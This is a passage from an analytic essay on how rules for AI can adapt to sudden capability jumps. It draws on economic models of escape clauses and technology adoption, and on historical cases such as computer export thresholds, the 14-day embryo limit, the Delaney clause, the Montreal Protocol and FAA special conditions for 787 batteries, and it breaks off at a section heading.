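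Obstfeld distinguishes two kinds of escape clause. The first states when officials may depart from a rule, and the second lets them decide but imposes a penalty for departing. Anthropic's escape clause, which depends on a rival's conduct, is of the first kind, as are most triggers. The drawback of this kind, as Mihov and Sibert point out, is that nobody can define the triggering state precisely. British law, for example, lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that ordinary circumstances are extreme. A penalty avoids this problem because the decision-maker's willingness to accept it is some evidence that the emergency is real. This is a considerable advantage when planning for capability jumps, which are hard to describe beforehand.

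Mihov and Sibert are sceptical of Lohmann's design for another reason. The design requires the government to choose exactly how much the central banker dislikes inflation and how large a penalty it faces for an override. It also requires people to believe that the government would override the banker in a crisis and only then, although the original problem was that people do not believe such promises.

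Their alternative is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for stable prices, while others would like to create surprise inflation, and the public cannot tell which are which. A new member of the second kind has a reason to vote for stable prices at first, because a reputation for toughness lowers expected inflation and makes a later surprise more effective. But the reputation is not worth keeping if it means ignoring a very large shock. The committee follows something like a rule in ordinary times and departs from it in emergencies, without a stated trigger or a penalty. Over a wide range of conditions in the model, it does better than either a rigid rule or discretion. This depends on members caring about their reputations over a whole term, and a jump in AI capability that changes conditions drastically within months might leave too little time for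 that.

### When nobody can describe the shock

Setting the escape cost this way assumes that the drafters know the range of shocks. In the example the right delay is either 1 month or 10, so they can safely set the cost between 9 and 144. Suppose instead that a lasting change in the pace of AI progress raises the right delay in ordinary times to 3 months. The agency now wants 5 and would lose 25 by obeying the rule of no delay, so it pays the escape cost of 16 every time. If society bears that charge, it loses 20 on each model, compared with only 9 if the agency had followed the obsolete rule. An escape clause suits a temporary emergency, but if the same emergency keeps recurring, somebody has to rewrite the rule.

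Flood and Isard propose their mixed strategy for events that officials rarely experience and do not understand, such as wars, market panics and "horizon-expanding inventions". To show that the strategy works, however, they have to specify how likely shocks of each size are, which they admit is "in an uneasy tension" with the claim that nobody understands these events. They also call it respectable to hold that the average size of such shocks is not finite. Their numbers are best read as proof that a rule with a penalty for overriding it can beat both a fixed rule and full discretion, but the numbers are of very little help in deciding how large the penalty should be for AI.

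Contract theorists started from the same gap. Two companies signing a long contract cannot list everything that may happen. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) adds that even if the parties foresee an event, they may be unable to describe it well enough for a court to verify that it occurred. The contract is therefore incomplete, and at some point it will give no instruction. The outcome then depends on who has the power to decide. Economists call this power a residual control right, and it normally belongs to the owner of the asset. If one firm buys another, for instance, the buyer's owner gains the right to decide about the acquired firm's assets in cases the contracts don't cover.

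Hart says in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* that these rights, like any other good, have a best allocation. Sometimes one owner should hold them all, and sometimes several should share them. For events that nobody can describe in advance, the drafters' main task is thus to settle who decides. They can specify who may call a meeting, how many votes a temporary restriction needs, how long it lasts and who may lift it, without saying what the emergency will be.

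If a model shows an ability outside every category listed in a law, and the law does not say who decides what to do, the developer has the residual control right because it owns the model. That may be sensible when speed and technical knowledge matter most. It is a poor arrangement if the developer is under heavy pressure to release, because the party most tempted to release the model is then the one deciding.

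Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, notes a well-known criticism by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who saw it as a major weakness that the theory assumed contracts were incomplete without explaining why. They argued that people who cannot describe an event may still foresee how much they would gain or lose from it, and can write a contract around those amounts. Drafters of AI rules could similarly require a response whenever a model could plausibly cause deaths or losses above some level, whatever the ability involved. Somebody must still judge what is plausible, so the choice of decision-maker would still matter, though less.

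### Models of adopting a risky technology

The models so far cover how to respond after a shock. Others cover how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning whether a disaster lies ahead. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a flaw that causes a disaster at an unknown time. If the disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

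The results depend on three assumptions. First, damage rises in proportion to the new technology's quality. Second, a disaster becomes less likely with each year that passes without one, and society learns this whether or not it uses the technology. Third, damage in each sector is at least as large as the output the new technology produces there.

A sector should switch to the new technology when its gain in output this year exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck. That loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of all the output lost and damage suffered from then on. If the technology initially has a 20% chance of being flawed, and a flaw takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The safest sectors switch first, and adoption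 speeds up only once society is fairly confident that the technology is not flawed.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. Their example assumes damage of between one and five times a sector's output and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

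There are two reasons. Faster growth makes the damage grow faster too, and it makes the far future so valuable that a few years' delay hardly matters by comparison. Both effects depend on the gap between the 4% discount rate and the growth rate of the new technology. An endless stream of losses that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% is worth 71 today, while one that grows at 3.8% is worth 500. Much of the effect's size therefore comes from the growth rate being so close to the discount rate. If growth reached 4%, the sums would become infinite and the model would stop working. The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of decades.

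In the model, a one-off improvement that leaves the growth rate unchanged raises this year's gain from switching, so more sectors should adopt, but a lasting rise in the growth rate eventually means that fewer should. A regulator who has just seen a jump often cannot tell which kind of change it was. If the jump also makes people think a disaster is more likely, that alone is a reason to slow down.

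Several changes to the assumptions reverse the main result or weaken it:

- If damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though it should still be gradual.
- If society learns about dangers mainly by using the technology, it may pay to adopt it early in a few sectors as an experiment.
- If regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption can again be best.

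The second condition matters a great deal for AI. Developers find some flaws only after millions of people start using a model, and for those flaws the paper's assumption that society learns at the same speed without adoption seems too strong. The assumption is more reasonable for dangers that testers can study in a laboratory. But any chance that the damage is large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

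In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax slows everyone down without changing this order. A tax set for each sector would correct the order, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors choose freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. They show that some such sandbox always improves on leaving firms alone, though a regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

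Acemoglu and Lensman describe two other models. In one, by Charles Jones, AI raises growth but has a small probability of killing everyone. Whether to use AI then depends mostly on how averse people are to risk and on whether ever more consumption keeps making them better off. In the other, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, existential risk first rises with growth and then falls as a richer society spends more on safety. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance, and that the best approach depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits.

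### When the harm is irreversible

All the caution in Acemoglu and Lensman's model comes from irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, the expected loss from getting stuck would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. But the model also assumes that sectors able to switch back can do so the moment a disaster strikes. An institution that needs six months to respond will suffer six months of damage even from a technology it can give up completely, so a slow regulator has reason to be more cautious than a fast one.

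Irreversible harm weakens the case for standards and liability. A court can order a company to compensate its victims, and the prospect of paying will make other companies more careful. This works badly if the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or if no court can still hear the case. It also works badly once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because nobody can recall the copies.

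Irreversible harm also changes how to set an escape cost. In the example of the testing agency, an escape cost that is too low produces discretion and a loss of about 4, while one that is too high produces the rigid rule and a loss of 5.95. If failing to respond to a jump does permanent damage, with a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the rigid rule's expected loss rises to 50.95, while discretion's stays at about 4. Drafters who are unsure of the right range should therefore set a low escape cost for temporary delays imposed by the agency. For a company that wants permission to drop safeguards it has promised, the escape cost should be high, because the irreversible mistake is to let the company out too easily.

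Commitments can be hard to reverse as well. A government that keeps its discretion now can still adopt a binding rule later, but once it has truly bound itself, it no longer has that choice. *Radical Optionality* responds to a dilemma much like Collingridge's by recommending that governments build the capacity to govern AI now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Building this capacity commits a government to very little, and without it the government could do little with its discretion after a jump in capability.

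## Historical cases: fixed limits that technology overtook

The simplest way to bind later decision-makers is to write a fixed limit into law. Three such limits came under heavy pressure once technology caught up with them. The United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, Britain barred scientists from growing human embryos for more than 14 days, and a 1958 US law banned cancer-causing food additives in any amount.

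### Export controls on fast computers

A fast computer can forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that a country with data from past nuclear tests can use simulations to reduce the number of new tests it needs, which also helps it hide its progress. The US government therefore required exporters to get a licence before selling fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia.

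Officials measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a rough proxy for military usefulness. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in 1998 that a higher figure meant greater raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a given task. The natural place to set the limit was the speed at which computers began to help weapons designers. The U.S. House Select Committee judged in *High Performance Computers* that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could be used for nuclear weapons work, though designers did not strictly need them.

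Then ordinary computers reached that speed. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 2,000 would have covered computers sold in ordinary electronics shops. Engineers had also learned to link many cheap computers into a cluster to work on one problem. Because MTOPS measured the speed of individual machines, a buyer could build a much faster system from computers that were each under the limit.

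The President could raise the limit, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions from 1993 to January 2002. Together they raised it nearly a thousandfold, from roughly 200 MTOPS to 190,000, doubling it about every ten months. A revision in January 1996 also sorted countries into four tiers, with China and Russia in the third, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes. Most of the increase came at the end, when the limit for the third tier rose to 28,000 in August 2000, then to 85,000, and to 190,000 in January 2002.

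Congress had tried to slow these increases. Its defence authorisation act for 1998 required the President to justify each change in a report covering whether foreign suppliers already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. Under *50 U.S.C. § 1211*, a new limit could take effect only 60 days after the report. The wait pushed part of the August 2000 change into the next fiscal year, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*. But a 60-day delay could do little to slow a limit that rose almost sevenfold in 17 months.

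The reports were also poor. GAO found that the report behind the January 2002 increase dealt with only the first of the three matters, and got it wrong. It predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten in the spring and found that only one was making such a server. Officials had taken the prediction from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

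The report stated that fast computers would be of little military value to countries that did not know how to use them, but it did not discuss China and Russia, which did know. The new limit exempted computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS, which Defense Department data showed could meet 98% of the department's own needs. Defense officials told GAO that the number was based on the market and the government's view of what it could still control, not on military applications, so in effect the limit no longer marked the speed at which computers became dangerous.

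The State Department conceded gaps in the report but defended the decision, arguing that buyers could link smaller computers together and that the government could no longer control fast computing effectively. GAO replied that a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found clusters inferior to single fast machines, and that countries of concern had struggled to build and run them.

GAO had the stronger argument about 2002. Exporters had applied for only 16 licences for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS during 2001, and the government had approved all but one, so the old limit was hardly restricting trade. The State Department was closer to the truth about the longer run. The Energy Department concluded in a 2001 report that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers, and within three years some desktops had reached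 that figure, at least on paper. By then, a limit low enough to hinder weapons design would have been too low to enforce.

In 2002 GAO reported that neither industry nor government still considered MTOPS a valid measure of computer performance. The President could change the control threshold by submitting a report and waiting a short time, but the Commerce Department said that only a new statute could replace the measure. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the computer provisions of the 1998 act. The United States replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops only after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of exporting countries, had adopted a similar standard. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records the change and finds that the President's justification had again failed to cover everything the law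 required.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The British government set up the Warnock Committee in 1982 in response to advances in IVF, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* The committee recommended a limit on embryo research in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Under this limit, nobody may grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, 2025). The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body.

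Mary Warnock, the philosopher who chaired the committee, admitted that the 14-day limit was partly arbitrary. But regulators needed a clear number, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". The limit also let people who disagreed about the moral status of the embryo live with the same law.

In 1990 no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days, so the limit did not restrict researchers for 26 years. In 2016 two teams published experiments that kept embryos alive for about 13 days, as Cavaliere (2017) reports in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. Calls to revise the rule followed immediately but had little effect at first. A workshop of the Nuffield Council, an independent British ethics body, concluded that Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific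 case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

Scientists could change their own guidelines faster than Parliament could change the law. Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reports that the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its 14-day limit on 26 May 2021 without setting a new one. *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the new guidelines recommended public engagement to inform changes in regulation. The guidelines do not override national law, so a British researcher who went past 14 days would still have been committing an offence.

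In 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended a longer limit but had no power to introduce one. Only Parliament can change the 1990 Act, which it has updated by statute just once, in 2008. In June 2026 Ruth Deech, a former head of the HFEA, told the House of Lords that the limit could be made extendable by statutory instrument, a kind of order that does not need a new Act. The minister agreed that the Act needed updating but said the government had no time for it in that session (Hansard, 2026).

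On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended an upper limit of 30 days for embryo research. Each project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own limit of up to 30 days, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the licence. The legal limit was still 14 days, ten years after the experiments that made it a practical constraint.

#### Embryo models

The Act's drafters also did not foresee that scientists would be able to use stem cells to make structures that mimic an early embryo, without fertilising an egg. These embryo models fall outside the existing British rules, according to a June 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, so the 14-day limit does not apply to them however closely they resemble embryos. British researchers have had a voluntary code of practice for work on them since 2024.

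The old definition could be stretched to cover the models, but the Council reports that a legal interpretation of this kind has effectively halted research on them in Australia. The Council proposes amending the Act to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, to forbid anyone from implanting a model in a womb, and to set up a regulatory sandbox in which the regulator can try out other rules. Parliament would have to fit these changes into the same crowded timetable.

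#### The dispute over 30 days

Supporters of the 30-day proposal argue that scientists cannot study a condition without observing the stage at which it arises. The extra time would let them observe the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the start of organ formation. The Council expects the research to help prevent miscarriages and improve IVF. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, makes this case in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, and argues that society, rather than scientists, should make the decision. The Council held a citizens' summit of about 110 people as part of its review.

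Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, responds in the same collection that the prohibition had little if any effect while nobody could break it, and that scientists began asking for an extension as soon as they could break it. She doubts that it was ever a moral constraint. She points out that the public heard about the benefits from the people who stand to gain most from the change, and that earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. The anti-abortion group Right To Life UK objects that the summit never voted on dropping the current limit, according to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026).

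Smajdor is right about the timing, but the rule is more than a symbol. Embryos can now survive past 14 days in the lab, and researchers destroy them at that point because the law requires it. The statute has held for years against people with a strong interest in changing it. The professional society's guideline was written by people in the field it restrained, and the society relaxed it after five years.

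### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause of 1958 prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in humans or animals. Congress added similar clauses to other laws in 1960 and 1962. A complete ban was easy to explain to voters, and it spared regulators from deciding how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, which scientists at the time could not determine.

But what counts as zero depends on the instrument. Suppose a chemical that causes cancer in rats seeps from a wrapper into food at five parts per billion. A laboratory that can detect 100 parts per billion will report that the food contains none. A later laboratory that can detect one part per billion will find the chemical, and the wrapper becomes illegal, although the food is the same. As chemists' instruments improved, the clause came to prohibit smaller and smaller risks, even though Congress had not decided to make it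 stricter.

A pesticide could be legal on grapes but illegal in raisins, because the law treated raw and processed food differently. For raw crops, regulators weighed health against the need for an "adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply", as Mintzer and Osteen (1997) explain in *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*. But drying fruit or pressing oil can concentrate a residue above the level permitted on the raw crop, and the law then treated the residue as an additive, subject to the Delaney clause. Resources for the Future's *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* describes this difference as the heart of the problem.

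Only Congress could change the clause, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to read an exception into it. In 1988 the agency found that four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) caused cancer, but it let their use continue because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court stopped this in 1992, when the clause was 34 years old. LexPlug's *Les v. Reilly* summarises the ruling as holding that the clause is an absolute prohibition, with no exception for tiny risks.

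After the ruling, Congress could either live with the literal text or rewrite it. In 1996 it unanimously passed the Food Quality Protection Act (EPA, *Summary of the Food Quality Protection Act*). The Act took pesticides out of the Delaney clause and gave raw and processed food the same standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The EPA must also count exposure through drinking water and add together exposures to pesticides that do harm in the same way (EPA, *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*). The clause continued to apply to food and colour additives, though MacArthur (1996), in *Food Quality Protection Act limits Delaney Clause*, saw some momentum for removing those too.

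Critics of the clause had long argued that a zero standard was bad for health. The American Council on Science and Health (2012) called it an anachronism that could keep foods that help prevent cancer off the market. More surprisingly, an environmental organisation also defended the change. The Environmental Working Group's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law* estimates that the clause had applied to perhaps 80 of about 8,000 uses of pesticides on food. Nearly all the others were subject to a test that weighed public health against farmers' profits. If this estimate is right, Congress relaxed the rule for about 1% of uses and replaced a weak test with a stricter one for nearly all the others. This is the easiest of the three relaxations to defend, because the evidence that some risks were very small was better and people got something in return.

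### Three ways for a fixed limit to fail

Over time, a proxy can stop tracking what lawmakers care about, as MTOPS did, and raising the threshold does not fix this. In the computer case, the law made it easy to change the threshold but not the measure, which was what had failed. Drafters could instead let a technical body replace a measure within weeks, while making the threshold harder to relax. Since a new measure can also hide a relaxation, whoever introduces it should have to show which machines would need a licence under the old measure and which under the new one. The same applies to AI laws that use compute thresholds.

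A limit can also give way once it starts to bind. Nobody has much reason to oppose a limit that nobody can yet reach, so easy agreement when lawmakers adopt it is weak evidence that people will hold to it later. Opponents appear when the technology arrives and the limit blocks something specific they want to do. This is close to time inconsistency, since the plan was attractive only while it required no sacrifice. AI companies face a similar problem, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral pause commitment will invite the suspicion that this commitment, too, was attractive only until it began to bind.

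The suspicion is not always fair, because limits would change at the same time if people were honestly learning. Scientists could say little about what they might discover in an embryo's third week until they could keep one alive through the second. The reason for a change is more informative than its date. In 1996, Congress had evidence that some of the risks were very small. The case for extending the embryo limit to 30 days depends mostly on larger benefits, which are relevant to a compromise over embryo research but do not change the moral status of a 15-day embryo. The justification for the 2002 computer limit was the weakest, since it relied on a market forecast and included little analysis of the danger.

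Better measurement can change what a rule means without any change to its text, as happened with the Delaney clause. Drafters can reduce this problem by naming a quantity and a test method, and by deciding in advance what happens when the method improves. AI capability thresholds need the same care, because testers who find a better way of prompting a model may uncover a dangerous ability it had all along. The developer would then have crossed the threshold without changing the model. But exempting developers just because the test had improved would be a mistake, since a newly discovered ability, unlike a trace of pesticide, may be a serious danger.

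Fixed limits can also fail when a new technology does much the same thing as the old one but falls outside the legal definition, as embryo models show. A broad standard of the kind Kaplow describes might have covered them, but it would have left scientists unsure what they were allowed to do.

These three cases don't show how often fixed limits fail, because they are well known for having been overtaken by technology. Limits that still work attract fewer reports and court cases. A fair estimate would need a list of limits chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. The cases also don't show that having no limit would have been better. The computer controls may have delayed some weapons work before clusters became practical, and the 14-day rule may have made the public willing to accept embryo research, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

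The three cases also provide little evidence about responding to rapid change. Embryologists had 26 years before their limit mattered. Congress took four years to respond to the pesticide ruling, but the delay did only modest harm. Computers came closest to AI's pace, and officials kept up only by repeatedly raising the limit, with less and less analysis of what they were allowing.

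## Historical cases: institutions built to revise their own rules

The 14-day limit and the Delaney clause had no revision procedure, so changing either one required a new statute. A few rules have both a revision procedure and funding for the research it needs. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) call this planned adaptation, and they searched US regulation for examples in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*.

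### Planned adaptation in US regulation

A programme counted only if somebody had committed in advance to re-examine the rule from scratch and somebody was making a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. The researchers assembled 32 federal initiatives that reportedly reviewed existing rules. They took 11 from a 1996 summary of agency reports, found 12 more by asking lawyers and officials, and added nine government-wide reforms.

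The researchers excluded more than half of the cases because they could not confirm that the agency had carried out the review or changed anything important. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, with no sign that anyone had kept them. Some other agencies gathered evidence or changed rules, but not both. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no revisions that resulted from them.

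Only five programmes were left: air quality standards, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Five out of 32 overstates how common planned adaptation is, because the list contained only initiatives that somebody had described as reviews. But the search was informal and may have missed good examples.

The air quality programme was the most developed. Congress required the EPA to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years from 1980. EPA staff summarise the research, outside scientists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the standard. Reviews often ran late, and some began only after lawsuits, but they made some standards stricter and others looser.

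Regulators also changed what they measured. They first tried to control visible smoke, then particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and later particles smaller than 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. By contrast, US officials controlling computer exports could raise the threshold but could not replace MTOPS as the measure. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. By the estimates McCray and colleagues cite, controls on particles account for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

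All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. In each case the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agency. The AI companies' self-enforced safety frameworks lack both this separation and this outside pressure.

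Agencies have understandable reasons to dislike the idea. A rule that may soon be relaxed is hard to enforce, changing course can look weak, and re-examining old rules uses money needed for new ones. More surprisingly, the companies and campaigners who lose fights over new rules rarely ask for reviews either. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect to be at a disadvantage each time a rule reopens. Kenneth Oye later added, at a conference summarised in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), that companies fear reviews will make rules stricter, while regulators fear they will encourage deregulation. Companies and regulators may therefore both oppose a review because nobody knows how it will end.

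A review also needs a secure budget. Scientists used to update the human nutrition standards about every five years, but the programme lost its core funding from the National Institutes of Health in 1995. After that, each review had to wait until someone found enough sponsors. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed nine government agencies to fund it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium adapted to the human gut might escape from a laboratory carrying genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but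 researchers appear to have complied.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed rooms with airlocks (P4), and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, a weaker bacterium could make up for a less secure room. The NIH prohibited a few experiments altogether.

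The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. Relaxing the guidelines was easier because, unlike Britain's 14-day rule, they had intermediate levels. Officials could move one type of experiment down a level without reopening whether the whole field should go ahead.

The danger turned out to be small, so this case doesn't show whether the NIH would have tightened the guidelines as readily as it loosened them. Tightening would have been harder, because laboratories would by then have built their research around the existing rules. The scientists who advised on the guidelines also came largely from the field that stood to gain from relaxing them.

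Still, the outcome was only partly luck. NIH researchers tested for the danger by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. Starting with strict rules also meant that overestimating the danger slowed research for a few years, whereas underestimating it could have caused an outbreak.

The guidelines applied only to institutions that received NIH money. Private companies could follow them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered bills to cover everybody but passed none. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that applied genetic engineering to dangerous germs. The lack of binding rules for private companies would matter much more for AI, because companies build the most capable models and do not depend on government research grants.

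### The Montreal Protocol

In the early 1980s, computer models predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would thin the ozone layer by a few per cent over many decades. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of clouds in the polar stratosphere. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as suspect, so the people monitoring the ozone layer missed the drop at first.

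Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the ozone hole. The original cuts were modest, with consumption of the main CFCs due to fall to half its 1986 level by the late 1990s. According to the text in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), this reduction would apply unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption of these CFCs, decided otherwise. If governments failed to agree, the limits would tighten, whereas under a sunset clause they would expire.

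The treaty also lets its members tighten limits on listed substances through a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years, and members can then change the limits in response. Under the wording quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment binds every member and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. No national parliament has to ratify it. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus, so the procedure has mostly saved them the wait for ratification and has not forced cuts on unwilling countries.

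Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the members used an adjustment to bring the end of CFC consumption in rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996, and an amendment to add further chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the adjustments were binding on all members from September 1993. The amendment took effect in June 1994, and only for countries that had ratified it. Decisions listed by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, show that members had to return to ratification at one meeting after another.

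Members can also adjust the weight the treaty gives each chemical, which reflects how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that members lowered the weight of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 in 1995. A hundred tonnes of it then counted as 60 instead of 70.

The slower route caused trouble when manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the list, so governments had to negotiate another amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in October 2016, and it took effect in 2019. They used the ordinary amendment procedure, which appears in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). An AI law with a fixed list of dangerous abilities would have the same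 weakness. Officials might quickly lower a threshold for hacking ability but need years to add another ability to the list.

The ozone treaty also benefited from conditions that AI governance may lack. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, they could develop substitutes, and the largest producer eventually supported a phase-out. The ozone hole surprised the modellers, but it gave governments a stronger reason to do what they were already discussing. A surprise that called for a completely different treaty would have been much harder to handle.

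### Special conditions for new aircraft

US aviation law has a procedure for technology that its existing rules do not cover. Under 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA must check whether its rules are adequate for any "novel or unusual" feature of a new aircraft. If they are not, it writes special conditions, which are binding requirements for that model. These are meant to make the aircraft as safe as the existing rules would make an ordinary design. The manufacturer helps draft them.

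An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified it, so a slow review delays the aircraft without leaving passengers unprotected. Most AI laws lack this advantage, because companies can usually release a new model without a regulator's permission.

The procedure allowed the FAA to act earlier on lithium-ion batteries than it had on nickel-cadmium ones. It wrote special rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after a series of fires and failures in small aeroplanes. Boeing told the agency in September 2004 that it wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in its 787. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) set nine requirements for them, well before the aircraft entered service. One required the design to rule out thermal runaway, in which a battery's temperature or pressure keeps rising uncontrollably.

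On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan because of a battery failure. Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), but these two events came within the fleet's first 52,000 hours, which is more than 380 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

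#### How the requirement failed

The requirement was sound, but Boeing and the FAA chose the wrong tests for it. They believed that only overcharging could cause thermal runaway. Boeing expected a short circuit inside one cell to stay within that cell, largely because of a single 2006 test in which the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell and the others survived. GS Yuasa ran that test at the temperature of an ordinary flight, about 10 to 15°C, and without the electrical grounding the battery would have in the aircraft. When the NTSB ran a similar test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C, the failure spread to every cell.

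The predicted failure rate had an equally weak basis. GS Yuasa estimated the rate for the 787 from about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether conditions in an aircraft were comparable. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a model's clean record in one setting, such as answering questions, as evidence that it would be safe working for days with access to other computers.

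By 2000, researchers working on car batteries for the Department of Energy had already found that a short circuit could start thermal runaway, which might then spread from cell to cell. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) concludes that the FAA might have required a better test if it had consulted experts outside aviation, but its staff relied mainly on Boeing's expertise. The FAA also sought comment late, publishing its proposed special conditions about three months after it approved Boeing's test plan in January 2007. When the pilots' union then asked for a guaranteed means of putting out a battery fire, the FAA made no changes, replying that its requirements were meant to prevent such fires.

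#### Grounding and repair

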